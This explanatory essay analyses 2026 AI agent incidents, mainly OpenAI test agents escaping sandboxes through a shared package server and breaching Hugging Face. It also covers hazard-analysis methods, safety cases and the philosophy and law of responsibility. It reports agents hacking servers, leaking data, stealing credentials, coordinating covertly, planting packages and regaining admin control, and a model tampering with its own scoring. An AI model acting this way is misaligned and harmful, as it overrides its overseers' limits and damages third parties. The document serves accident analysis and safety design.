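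An agent can fail by not considering a legitimate option, such as stopping or asking. The closest published wording for this failure is in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025), which lists "insufficient consideration of alternative courses of action" among the decision-making faults that can lead to an incident. The paper adds that such labels describe observable behaviour and do not assume a human-like mind.

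Ignoring an option is a different fault from considering it and wrongly rejecting it. The Business Times' *Who is accountable when an AI agent decides?* describes a personal assistant agent that has to book its user into a class at midnight. The example apparently comes from a discussion paper by a Singapore government working group, and may be hypothetical. The server with the user's data is down for maintenance, so the agent hacks it and leaks other people's information. Its reasoning shows that it would normally have checked with her, but it decided that she was asleep and that the class might fill up. The agent therefore considered asking but chose badly, which Ezell and colleagues list as a separate fault. The newspaper's columnist writes that nobody could have predicted the hack. That seems too generous, because somebody gave the agent a deadline and a server that might be down, but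 didn't tell it what to do if it got stuck while its user was asleep.

It also makes little sense to fault an agent for not using an option it was never given. No person was available to OpenAI's agents during the July runs, so the developers are partly responsible for the agents' failure to ask for help.

Responders also have options. OpenAI's on-call staff must have considered stopping the run on 27 June, since they advised that it was not necessary. They may have missed the options between stopping the run and letting it continue, such as blocking agents from writing to the server, or pausing the run for an hour while they asked other teams whether they had seen anything similar.

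Ezell and colleagues sort the causes of incidents into the system (its training and design), the context (the task, tools and information) and the agent's own errors. The aviation scheme they draw on also has levels for supervision and the organisation, but theirs has no obvious place for an engineer who lets a run continue, which limits its use for judging a company.

### Guidewords, pre-mortems and unsafe commands

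The British chemical company ICI developed HAZOP (hazard and operability study) in the 1960s. A team goes through a design piece by piece and writes down what each piece is supposed to do. It then applies a fixed set of guidewords to that intention: no, more, less, as well as, part of, reverse and other than, often with early, late, before and after. For each resulting deviation that makes sense, the team works out what could cause it, what would follow and what would stop it.

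For a tap that should run clean water into a bath, the guideword "more" gives a flood, and "reverse" gives bathwater flowing back up the tap. This backflow can happen if the spout is under water when mains pressure drops, which is one reason taps sit above the rim. Few people would think of it without the prompt. Guidewords are useful because a team applies them mechanically, and so briefly considers combinations that it would otherwise skip based on experience.

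A pre-mortem, which the psychologist Gary Klein popularised in a 2007 article, takes less work. Before a project starts, the leader asks the team to suppose that it has failed badly, and everyone privately writes down why. For an agent test, the leader might say that it is next month and another company has just found the agents on its servers. The exercise uses hindsight bias, since people find an outcome easier to explain once they treat it as settled. It also gives a junior engineer with a private worry an excuse to mention it. The evidence for pre-mortems is modest. A 1989 experiment by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington, which supporters often cite, found that people gave fuller and more concrete explanations for an outcome they took as certain, but it did not test whether the explanations were right.

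Both methods can miss the decisions people make while a system is running. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) partly to deal with these. The analyst starts from the losses to avoid, draws a diagram of who controls what and what information comes back to them, and then examines every command. A command can be unsafe in four ways:

- Nobody gives it when the situation requires it.
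- Somebody gives it when it causes harm.
- It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order.
- It stops too soon or goes on too long.

STPA treats people as controllers in the same way as software, so the analyst examines "halt the run" as closely as "close the valve". On 27 June nobody at OpenAI gave the command to halt, and on 7 July somebody gave the command to resume, too early. The analyst then asks why a sensible person would make such a mistake, and often finds that some information never reached them. The leaders of OpenAI's July response did not know about the agents' message board. An analyst who had drawn the diagram in April would have looked for an arrow from the teams who might notice a problem to the people who can stop a run, and might have found none.

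### A shared package service, worked through

Suppose a developer runs one package service for many agents. The service is meant to supply an approved software package when an agent asks for one. Applying the guidewords to this intended use gives entries like these.

| Guideword | Unplanned use or failure | Control |
|---|---|---|
| No | The package is missing, and the agent looks for another way to get it | Check that tasks are possible; let the agent hand one back |
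| More | Agents send so many requests that the service fails | A limit for each agent, and an alarm when one reaches it |
| As well as | Agents leave files as well as fetching them, and other agents read the files | No writing by agents; a separate copy of the service for each run |
| Part of | The service supplies the package but keeps no record of which agent asked | A separate login for each agent |
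| Other than | The service fetches something that is not a package, from an address that is not a package registry | Staff load packages in advance, and the service has no outside connection |
| Reverse | An agent supplies a package, and other machines install it | Machines verify where a package came from before installing it |
| After | Logins or stored files still work when the run is over | Cancel logins and erase the store after each run |

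Nearly all of these happened in some form in OpenAI's systems between May and July. Two are less well known than the message board. OpenAI reports that in July, agents put their own material in the server's store under the name of a trusted item, so a machine requesting the original could have received theirs instead. OpenAI found no evidence that any machine ran it. On 19 July, agents running on a different research model found key material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator control of the server.

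OpenAI did list some hazards: uncontrolled outgoing traffic, contact with prohibited addresses, and network activity that staff could not properly see or trace. These all concern an agent's use of the network. The list omits what agents might do to one another or to the server itself, which an analyst would be led to consider by the guide words "as well as" and "reverse".

This table is much easier to fill in after July than before. A team working in April would have listed more hazards, including many that never occurred, and someone would have had to decide which ones to spend money on. But several of these controls were ordinary practice long before AI agents existed. A team could have justified separate logins, or read-only access for users who only need to read, without predicting a message board.

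### Why the list is never finished

An agent that can choose among 20 actions at each of 50 steps has about 10⁶⁵ possible sequences, and some of the runs in Anthropic's incidents lasted more than a thousand steps. No team can review every sequence, but it can review the functions of each tool, which are far fewer, and state what must never happen in any sequence.

What such a rule covers depends on its wording. When OpenAI rebuilt its package server on 5 and 6 July, it removed the shared login from new research work and restricted the kinds of request agents could make. Two days later agents were leaving notes again, this time in folder names. A ban on writing files would not have covered this, whereas a rule that no agent's actions on the server may be visible to another agent would have covered both methods. Somebody would still have had to test whether the server enforced that rule.

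Because any list of hazards will have gaps, engineers add measures that do not depend on it. Giving an agent only the permissions its task needs, known as least privilege, leaves fewer hazards to overlook. Engineers also assume that any single control may fail, watch for behaviour that no one predicted, and practise shutting the system down. A companion report on agents to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) sets out ten principles that cover similar measures, including least privilege, runtime assurance and interruptibility.

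Shutting down every copy of an AI system can take days. OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face breach on 20 July. By 23 July, staff had reported shutting down all work using that family of models, but on 29 July they found one more version and shut that down too. A drill beforehand might have shown where all the copies were.

### When three safeguards are worth little more than one

Suppose three controls stand between an agent and the internet, and each fails 5 per cent of the time. If the failures are independent, all three fail together one time in 8,000 (0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05).

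Now suppose that the controls share a weakness, such as one password that opens all of them, and that this weakness is present 1 per cent of the time. The probability that all three controls fail becomes 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.000125, or about 1.01 per cent, which is roughly 80 times as high. Adding a fourth independent control of the same quality would leave the total at almost exactly 1 per cent, so the developer would do better to look for the shared weakness.

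Even this calculation is optimistic, because it treats failures as random, like a valve sticking. An agent may try one thing after another until something works. Once it has found a flaw in a control, that control can fail every time, and agents that share a message board can tell each other about the flaw.

On 19 July OpenAI's agents read 956 secrets in a cloud storage service, including master keys for the package server and login details for the security monitoring tool's sensors. The tool had already raised the alarm by then. Containment and monitoring are supposed to be separate layers, but one service held credentials for both. OpenAI now says that each security objective needs several overlapping, independent controls.

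Monitors that read a model's written reasoning also share a weakness, because they all rely on the model to write down what it is doing. Anthropic disclosed in August that it had accidentally trained on this reasoning in a fraction of its runs. It tries hard to avoid this because such training may teach a model to hide its actual reasoning. A second monitor reading the same text would not help much if a model did this.

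The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems are bound to have accidents because their parts interact in ways operators cannot follow, and one failure leads to the next too quickly for anyone to step in. He also warned that safety devices add parts, and therefore interactions. OpenAI's package server fits that warning. The company used it partly to keep agents from contacting public package registries directly, but it became their main way out.

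The rest of Perrow's theory fits less well. Weeks passed between the first signs and the breach, and OpenAI could have stopped the tests at any point if it had accepted a delay. Perrow himself thought that most accidents, including the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986, had more ordinary causes in management.

### How warnings come to look normal

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan describes the rubber seals in the joints of the space shuttle's booster rockets, which hot gas was never supposed to damage. From 1981, some boosters came back with damaged seals. Engineers studied the damage, concluded that there was still a margin of safety and recorded the risk as acceptable. When they found more damage, they had a precedent for accepting it. On an unusually cold morning in January 1986, a joint failed during *Challenger*'s launch, and seven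 people died. Vaughan found that the managers had mostly followed their own rules. They had accepted the warning signs one step at a time, and each step had looked reasonable. She called this gradual acceptance the normalisation of deviance.

People who review alerts from AI training face the same temptation. In April Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for about a month and flagged more than 10 per cent of those in use for problems ranging from reward hacking to broken tasks. It also found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed alerts from automated monitors as false positives, so flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have.

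OpenAI's case is a little different because NASA's engineers saw the same kind of damage for years, while the warnings about OpenAI's message board reached different teams at different times. Vaughan's term for this is structural secrecy, which means that an organisation's division of work keeps information from the people who need it even though nobody is hiding anything. Teaching responders to be more suspicious would not have solved that problem, because somebody had to bring the reports together.

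### What OpenAI and Anthropic changed

After an accident, a company has to prevent it from happening the same way again. It can also look for other ways an accident could happen, but a new measure widens that search only if it could reveal a hazard that nobody has encountered yet.

Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that in August OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error part of training, for two weeks on models it intended to deploy, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. The pauses gave the company some time to look at the risks.

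Much of the plan in OpenAI's August report blocks known routes. The company restricted outgoing connections and moved risky work into stronger sandboxes. Its examples of behaviour that staff must report upwards, such as unauthorised coordination between agents, closely resemble what had just happened. Other parts of the plan go further. The new design assumes that any single machine or service may be compromised. OpenAI is also adding tripwires, which are decoys that set off an alarm when an agent touches them and can catch an agent even if nobody predicted its route. It plans audits to find kinds of misbehaviour that its existing tests miss, and its alignment tests will also cover models it does not intend to release.

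Under the new rule, staff should pause a run unless they can show within 30 minutes that an alert is false. This is a good answer to normalisation, because "We see this all the time" does not show that an alert is false. On 27 June the responders decided that a genuine alert did not require a halt, and the new rule would not have let them continue the run. The rule leaves a gap, however, because OpenAI describes it as part of its monitoring of models' reasoning, whereas the June alert came from a network security tool. A broader escalation plan is supposed to cover security signals, but in August OpenAI was still developing it, along with the means to end a test automatically if nobody answers the alert.

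On 28 September OpenAI proposed a more ambitious method, the safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Unlike a checklist, which a developer can pass by completing the items, a safety case requires the developer to argue that the system is safe and give evidence that a reviewer can challenge. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls for structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It describes full safety cases as "an aspirational north star", because new behaviour at each level of ability makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

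Some of the details do widen the hazard analysis. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, developers should look for gaps by attacking every service that a model could reach during training, and should store agents' transcripts in a form that nobody can edit. If OpenAI had followed the first recommendation in the spring, it would have had to examine the package server. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* adds that several senior managers should review each safety case, that any one of them should be able to veto the run, and that a run should pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time.

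The September guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of models inside or outside the company. They would presumably have covered the Medicare agent, since OpenAI was training it to do research. On a strict reading, they would not have covered the Hugging Face breach, which happened during an evaluation, and they certainly would not cover an accident like the one at PocketOS. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, closes most of that gap. It requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before release. It also says that the responsible approach is to train frontier models without live internet access. OpenAI now has teams of its strongest models continuously trying to reach the internet, escape their boundaries or contact agents they are supposed to be isolated from. This is a serious search for new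 routes to those three goals, but agents had already achieved all three by July, so it is less likely to reveal a new kind of harm.

A safety case can also go wrong because the people who write it want a particular answer. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod that had a safety case caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing 14 people. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the writers of the safety case had assumed from the start that an aircraft with decades of service was safe, and had missed the fire hazard. Giving reviewers a veto helps only if they look for what the safety case left out.

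Anthropic's post of 31 August, like OpenAI's plan, starts with fixes for earlier failures. It asks outside evaluators to confirm before every test that the sandbox has no internet connection, to check that each task is solvable, and to phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of claims ("You do not have internet access"). Each request addresses a problem in the tests that Anthropic had wrongly believed were offline. A new monitor also blocks an agent's attempt to escape, ends the task and alerts a person.

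Two other measures could reveal hazards that past accidents have not. Before a test, evaluators should have the model try to break out of its sandbox, to find holes that no person has thought of. The model should have no internet access, ideally be inside a second sandbox, and have instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. Anthropic also deliberately trained a model in 80 environments that earlier models had exploited or that reviewers had found exploitable. In simulations, that model attacked other organisations' systems, as agents had done in July, but it also tampered with its own scoring and gave advice on making biological weapons to satisfy a grader. None of the summer's incidents involved anything like the weapons advice. This experiment comes closest to a search for new kinds of harm, although the simulations may exaggerate what a real model would do, and Anthropic's released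 models did not behave as badly in them.

Neither company can settle the matter with procedures alone. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, wrote after resigning that the discussion had to go deeper than specific rules or new laws and deal with culture. In *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, the blogger thezvi quotes him and adds that people determined to game a rule will find a way. Under the 30-minute rule, for example, a tired responder who wants to keep a run going can persuade himself that an alert is false.

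### Blameless postmortems

A hazard analysis depends on people reporting the odd things they see, including their own mistakes. Software companies try to encourage this with blameless postmortems, the no-fault reviews that Anthropic invoked in July. Similarly, American pilots have been able to report errors to NASA in confidence since 1976, and the regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days.

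The main argument for blamelessness is that people who expect punishment keep quiet. Amy Edmondson, who studies organisations at Harvard, compared hospital nursing units in a 1996 paper and found that the better-led ones recorded more drug errors, the opposite of what she expected. She concluded that nurses there were probably more willing to report errors, though her small study could not show this directly. Punishing the engineer who let OpenAI's run continue in June would not fix the missing link between the teams, and if fear suppresses reports, it would probably make the next engineer more guarded about what they log.

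The objection is that nobody is held responsible. A review can describe an alert that "did not lead to a halt" as if no one had made a decision, when somebody chose not to halt the run and somebody else chose to operate without a rule about when to do so. Outsiders have particular reason to be suspicious, because they did not agree to be involved. A hospital that reviews its own errors is dealing with its own patients, but Hugging Face and Services Australia never agreed to let another company learn from experiments on their servers.

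Much of this objection disappears if blamelessness applies to staff and not to the organisation. A company can promise an on-call engineer that she will not lose her job over an honest mistake, and still state publicly that it lacked a rule it should have had and will pay for the damage. Staff who have this promise have less reason to hide the truth, so the company can give a fuller account of its failings. The promise needs limits, though. The aviation scheme does not protect deliberate violations, crimes or accidents, and an AI company could likewise exclude anyone who hides a log or switches off a monitor without permission.

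Senior managers are a harder case, because they decide how much safety work to fund and when to restart. A review that excuses them as just another part of the system would excuse nearly everything the organisation did. IT之家 reports that under OpenAI's September guidelines, the leaders in charge of a training run should answer for its safety case and for the response to any incident, and that this should count in their performance reviews. A vice-president whose bonus depends on incidents may find reasons not to call something an incident. Judging leaders on how they respond, rather than on how many incidents they declare, reduces that risk, as does letting the on-call engineer declare an incident without asking them.

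## The argument that nobody is to blame, and the replies

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argued that when a learning machine does harm, there may be nobody who deserves blame. This goes further than a blameless postmortem, which withholds blame that somebody may well deserve. If Matthias was right, a company has a good moral excuse whenever its agent does something the company could not predict.

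### Matthias's argument

It runs roughly like this:

1. A person is to blame for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and had enough control over what happened.
2. The maker of a learning machine can neither predict nor control its particular acts.
3. The operator can't either, because no manual describes what the machine will do.
4. Nobody can sensibly blame the machine itself.
5. So when such a machine does harm, nobody is to blame.

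Matthias starts with ordinary products. An operator can learn from a machine's instructions what it will do, which gives her control over it and makes her answerable for the results. A man who burns down his house with a candle is at fault, but if the candle exploded, the manufacturer is at fault, because candles are not supposed to explode.

Learning machines upset this arrangement. One of Matthias's examples is a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so he misses an important meeting. The lift had changed its own settings since it left the factory, and the manufacturer could not have predicted that wait. In another example, a robot pet learns that galloping saves battery power and runs into a child.

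Some of this describes AI agents well. Matthias wrote that an agent acts out of its maker's sight, so the maker may not learn of a fault until much later. OpenAI, for example, found out about the Medicare breach almost two months after it happened. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) extends his argument to the people who give agents tasks, because errors or outsiders' instructions can divert an agent from its prompt. The paper concludes that blaming any one individual is hard, which is a weaker claim than saying that nobody is to blame.

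Matthias's argument fits AI agents poorly in one respect. It relies heavily on machines that keep learning while they work, whereas most AI agents run on a model that stays fixed after training. A developer can therefore test the same model in a difficult situation thousands of times before anyone uses it. The lift's manufacturer could not do that, because the lift kept learning after it was sold and had changed somewhat by the time it stranded the executive.

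### Sparrow on weapons

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an aircraft controlled by AI that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their arms. He finds nobody to blame. The programmers are at fault if they were negligent, but they may have warned the army that the machine could choose wrong targets. The more the machine decides for itself, the more blaming the programmers resembles blaming parents for what their grown-up children do. A commander who orders artillery fire accepts the risk of a stray shell, and Sparrow agrees that the same goes for the autonomous weapons of his day. But he thinks it would be unfair to blame a commander for a target the machine chose for itself. Punishing the machine makes no sense unless it can suffer.

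Sparrow concludes that armies should not use such weapons, because a just war requires that someone can answer for the deaths. His reasoning weakens the gap as an excuse for companies, because if nobody could answer for what an agent did, the company had a reason not to release it where it could affect other people's computers. Sparrow compares these weapons to child soldiers, who are not fully responsible for what they do and whose commanders do not fully control them. The commander is plainly to blame for sending children to fight, even though it may be hard to say who is to blame for a particular killing.

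### Foreseeing the general kind of act

Matthias's argument depends on the word "particular". A drunk driver cannot predict whom he will hit or where, but he is still to blame because he could foresee that he might hit someone. The lift's manufacturer could similarly foresee that a system designed to shorten the average wait might leave somebody stranded. A rule that sends a lift to anyone who has waited five minutes would have got the executive to his meeting without anyone having to predict his particular case.

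Matthias addresses this in a footnote, where he accepts that makers can predict a machine's behaviour statistically but replies that statistics can't rule out errors. That is true, but people can be at fault for ignoring a risk that was far from certain. In another footnote he concedes that a manufacturer may be responsible for selling such lifts without proper warning. This weakens his argument a good deal, because most complaints against AI companies concern their decisions about whether to run an agent and what to connect it to, rather than the agent's individual steps.

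Vallor and Vierkant (2024), in *Find the Gap*, credit Johannes Himmelreich and Deborah Johnson with a related reply, that whoever deploys a "predictably unpredictable" system is responsible for the harm because they could have declined to use it. The usual objection is that society would then lose the system's benefits. Matthias describes a program that looks for lung cancer in places with no senior pathologist. Its designers made it err towards false alarms, which are less dangerous than missed cancers. Some healthy people will be badly frightened as a result, but it is hard to see what the designers did wrong.

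Both sides can be right about different cases. The clinic had no safer way to get a diagnosis, and the patients who ran the risk also stood to benefit. OpenAI could have run its July tests without a route to the internet, and Hugging Face had nothing to gain from the risk. Releasing something unpredictable is therefore blameworthy when a reasonable precaution is available, or when the benefits do not justify the danger to the people exposed to it.

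Champagne, in *“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”* (2025), objects that nobody can foresee and limit what a truly autonomous machine does, almost by definition. But he means autonomy in a strict sense, close to free will, and he grants that a robot was not truly autonomous if its manufacturer had some input in what it did. By that standard, the agents of 2026 are not truly autonomous. Anthropic's reruns showed that a direct prohibition or a working way to give up could stop its models, so the company had plenty of input in what they did.

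### Whether there is a gap at all

Tigard (2020), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, denies that the technology creates a responsibility gap. Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, summarises his reasoning as a choice between two cases. Either we can trace responsibility to some human, so nothing is missing, or there is no suitable person or machine to blame, so the demand for blame was a mistake. We already hold owners to account when their dogs bite, although no owner controls everything a dog does. Vallor and Vierkant add that people often act without full knowledge or control of what they are doing, because of biases, hunger or tiredness, and we still hold one another responsible.

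Peter Königs takes a middle position, which Champagne quotes and attacks. Königs accepts that responsibility gaps may occur, but only where nobody was careless or malicious, and he thinks we need not worry much about those. Champagne replies that a responsibility gap is a problem by definition, much as a calamity has to bother somebody to count as one. This looks like a point about words. If everyone took proper care and an agent still did harm, the victim needs help and perhaps money, but it is unclear why she also needs someone to blame. Königs would not excuse a careless company, however autonomous its agent was, and that is what matters when judging a company.

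Danaher goes further and welcomes some responsibility gaps, namely those that arise from tragic choices, such as a doctor's choice between two patients when she can save only one. Whatever she does, she may feel guilty and others may blame her. If a machine decides, nobody has to bear that guilt or blame, and Danaher thinks we should sometimes accept this and not look for someone to hold responsible. The choice must really be tragic, the system must be reliable, and people must openly discuss the decision to delegate beforehand. He suggests social insurance for unexpected harm.

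Danaher also discusses agency laundering, in which an organisation obscures its own part in an outcome by blaming a machine. His example is Facebook, which pointed to the complexity of its algorithms when they helped advertisers target antisemites. His argument does little to excuse AI companies for the incidents of 2026, because none of those incidents involved a tragic choice. Nobody would have suffered if an agent had given up on a hacking exercise or a search for spending figures.

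### When the group is responsible

A company might do something it should not have done even though every employee acted reasonably. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argued in *Group Agency* (2011) that an organisation can bear responsibility beyond that of its members. In their view, it must face a morally significant choice, have the understanding and evidence to judge its options, and control which one it takes.

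Their argument depends partly on a quirk of voting. Suppose three managers must decide whether to restart a test. They agree that it should restart only if the repair is sound and they understand why the agents kept escaping.

| | Repair sound? | Cause understood? | Restart? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Manager B | Yes | No | No |
| Manager C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

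If the company votes on the two questions and acts on the answers, it restarts the test, even though two of its three managers think it should not. If the test then does harm, manager A made an honest mistake, and the other two opposed restarting it. But the company had two warnings and used a procedure that discarded both. It makes sense to say that the company should have done better, and to expect it to change how it makes decisions.

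List (2019) suggests in *Group Responsibility* that recognising groups in this way may avoid responsibility gaps where individuals' shares of blame do not add up to the harm. List (2021) compares AI systems with organisations and proposes that regulators allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if they function as moral agents or if some arrangement transfers liability for their actions. Da Silva (2022) replies in *Autonomous artificial intelligence and liability* that building moral agents is too much to ask, and that transferring liability can fill a gap only by applying rules of group responsibility that we already have good reason to accept. If he is right, a company is responsible for its AI agent on much the same basis as for its trucks.

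Blaming a group has drawbacks. A fine falls partly on shareholders and staff who did nothing wrong, and Vallor and Vierkant doubt that a fine would satisfy victims of a grave harm if no person took any blame. Managers can also avoid blame by shifting it to the company. List and Pettit, though, hold that the company's responsibility is in addition to its members' own.

### Culpable ignorance

A company may sincerely say that nobody there knew of the danger when the agent started work. Holly Smith's *Culpable Ignorance* (1983) explains why this may not excuse it. She describes a doctor who damages a premature baby's eyes by giving it too much oxygen, unaware of the danger because he has not read the latest issue of his medical journal. Smith calls his failure to read the journal the "benighting act" and the treatment he gives because of his ignorance the "unwitting act". She asks whether he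 is to blame for both or only for the first, since another doctor may be just as lazy and never meet such a baby.

Gideon Rosen, in papers from 2003 and 2004, accepts that ignorance can be culpable but doubts that we can often show it. The doctor is to blame for his ignorance only if he is to blame for not reading the journal. But perhaps he did not realise that he ought to read it, in which case we have to look for a still earlier fault. On Rosen's view, the search ends only at a moment when the doctor did something he knew to be wrong. Such moments are hard to find, even in our own lives, so Rosen thinks we should rarely be confident in blaming anyone.

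William FitzPatrick replied in 2008 that a person can be to blame for ignorance that comes from laziness, arrogance or indifference, if we could reasonably have expected him to do something about it. This holds even if he never thought he was doing wrong. George Sher's *Who Knew?* (2009) describes a mother who leaves the family dog in a hot van while she collects her children from school. A quarrel at the school takes hours, she forgets the dog, and it collapses from the heat. She never chose to do anything she knew to be wrong, yet most people would hold her responsible.

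Suppose that a team plans to give its agents a shared package server. Company rules require a three-day hazard review first, but the team leader skips it to meet a deadline. Two weeks later, the agents use the server to break into another firm. Skipping the review was the benighting act, and starting the agents was the unwitting act. Smith's analysis applies only if a competent review would have found the danger. If such a review would have missed it, the leader is still at fault for breaking the rule, but skipping the review does not explain her ignorance.

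On Rosen's view, whether she is to blame depends on what she was thinking. If she knew that it was wrong to skip the review and did it anyway, she meets his condition of knowingly doing wrong. But she may have thought the review was a formality that never found anything, because her managers had let every other team skip it, and they may have seen nothing wrong with that either. FitzPatrick's standard gives a clearer answer. She had a written rule and could have asked someone what it was for, so it was reasonable to expect better of her. A leader with no rule and no relevant experience has a much better excuse, and the question is then whether whoever ran the company without a rule is to blame.

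Rosen's doubts are harder to sustain in organisations than in private life, because organisations keep minutes, waivers and logs, which sometimes show that a person saw the risk and went ahead. And if a group can know things, a company that wrote a rule requiring hazard reviews already knew why the reviews mattered, even if the team leader had forgotten.

### The problem of many hands

When many people contribute to a harm, each contribution can look too small or too innocent to blame, and then nobody answers for the whole. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this "the problem of many hands" when writing about officials in large governments, and Helen Nissenbaum applied it to computing in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996). One of her cases is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987 through a combination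 of faulty software, missing safety hardware and poor handling of early reports.

OpenAI's staff are a modern example. Some of them trained the research model to persist, others gave the test agents a shared login, and one team saw the message board in May, but none of them broke into Hugging Face. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) cites Nissenbaum in warning that AI agents may leave responsibility "so diffuse as to lose its bite". Vallor and Vierkant add that when work is spread so widely, those harmed can seldom confront the people involved. In their view, people learn to act responsibly partly by facing the anger and hurt of others.

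Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility* (2024), thinks the problem is too much responsibility rather than a gap in it. He borrows Bernard Williams's case of a careful lorry driver who, through bad luck, runs over a child. The driver is not to blame, but Kiener says he is answerable because he caused the death and had a duty to guard against accidents. If the parents ask, the driver owes them an account of what he did, and it would be callous to tell them that the accident had nothing to do with him.

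Kiener then imagines a self-driving car that crashes because its software speeds up when the fog briefly clears and its owner has fitted tyres with less grip. Neither factor alone would have caused the crash, and neither the engineer nor the owner was careless, but both still have to answer for it. A person can be fully responsible without being solely responsible, because responsibility doesn't shrink when more people share it. This rules out the excuse "I was only one of many", but a victim still doesn't know which of forty people to ask first, and Kiener acknowledges that having so many people responsible is hard to manage in practice. A company can make it easier by answering for all of them.

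### The moral crumple zone

Sometimes blame concentrates on the wrong person. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a human who absorbs the blame when an automated system fails, protecting the system and its builders as the crumpling front of a car protects the people inside. In 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian in Arizona. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company, but the backup driver, Rafaela Vasquez, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She bore some blame because she had been looking at her phone, but federal investigators also criticised Uber's risk assessment and its supervision of drivers who had to watch a car that mostly drove itself.

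The on-call staff at OpenAI who advised on 27 June that the run need not stop could be treated the same way. Their decision stands out in the timeline, so readers naturally focus on it. Yet they had probably not designed the server, trained the model or decided that runs could continue while an alert was unresolved.

The responders are not a pure case of Elish's idea, because they made a decision and understood much of what they saw. An individual can deserve some blame while the organisation deserves more. How much each deserves depends on what each could have changed. The responders could have stopped one run, whereas their managers could have required a halt after every such alert.

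### Taking responsibility without being to blame

Some philosophers hope to close the gap by having someone voluntarily take responsibility, as a woman who did nothing wrong might offer to pay for a neighbour's window that her visitor broke. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose that a person of high standing could accept "blank check" responsibility in advance for whatever a military robot does. Kiener's *Can we bridge AI’s responsibility gap at will?* examines whether somebody could take responsibility with a declaration after the harm. He argues that this can at most make a person answerable, and cannot make anyone deserve blame or punishment.

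A company that agrees before a test to take responsibility for any damage has a reason to make the test safer, since it does not know how much damage there will be. If it waits until afterwards, it can look at the damage and choose what to take responsibility for.

Anthropic later promised to approach the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". An organisation that goes only this far accepts a duty to explain what happened, repair the harm and prevent a recurrence, but it does not accept that it did wrong or that anyone may justly resent it. The promise does not clear it of blame either, because a company can accept more responsibility than it has to and still be to blame.

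To accept blame, a company has to name something it could and should have done differently at the time. OpenAI did this in Australia when it said it should have told those affected much sooner. A company that says only "We take full responsibility" commits itself to little more than the woman with the broken window did and, unlike her, does not offer to pay.

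## Suing or prosecuting over the Hugging Face breach under existing law

Hugging Face could sue OpenAI for damages over the July breach, but its chief executive, Clem Delangue, has said he has no plans to. *Hugging Face потребовала от OpenAI $100 млн после инцидента с ИИ-атакой* (2026) reports his CNN interview, in which he said the company has about 200 staff and neither the means nor the wish to fight long court cases against the biggest AI developers. He also thinks cooperation matters more at the moment. But he called the attack a crime and said existing law should hold companies responsible for such mistakes.

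He has time to change his mind, since California's deadlines for such claims are mostly two years or more. A non-profit sued OpenAI over the breach in September 2026, and California did so in November. Neither claims negligence, the usual way to recover money after an accident. Whether the harm was a surprise matters more in negligence than in almost any other claim, so a possible negligence claim by Hugging Face is worth examining.

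### Duty, breach, causation and loss

A plaintiff suing for negligence has to prove that the defendant owed it a duty of care and broke that duty, causing a loss that the law compensates. In California, where OpenAI has its headquarters, everyone has a general duty to take ordinary care in managing their property and conduct. Courts hesitate to extend this duty to harm done by someone else, such as a burglary that a landlord might have prevented. OpenAI could hardly rely on that exception, because the agents were its own software running on its own computers.

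To show that OpenAI broke the duty, Hugging Face would have to name something that a reasonably careful developer would have done and OpenAI did not. Two good candidates are stopping the run on 27 June, when the on-call staff let it continue, and finding out why the agents kept escaping before restarting the tests, which the company did not do when it restarted them on 7 July. California does not let a plaintiff prove carelessness by pointing to repairs the defendant made afterwards, since companies might then put off repairs. Hugging Face therefore could not use the later removal of the package server in this way, but it could presumably use OpenAI's August report on what staff knew and when.

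Whether Hugging Face could prove causation depends on which precaution it says OpenAI should have taken. If OpenAI had kept the tests off, the breach would plainly not have happened. If Hugging Face complained of poor monitoring instead, it would have to show that better monitoring would have led somebody to stop the run in time. OpenAI has made that easier to show by saying that its current monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach.

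OpenAI could also try to make others bear part of the damages. California courts reduce damages by the plaintiff's share of the fault, so OpenAI might point to weaknesses in Hugging Face's security. The Indian Express adds that defendants can bring claims against one another, as a shop that sold a faulty product may pursue the manufacturer. JFrog, which makes the package server, might face such a claim.

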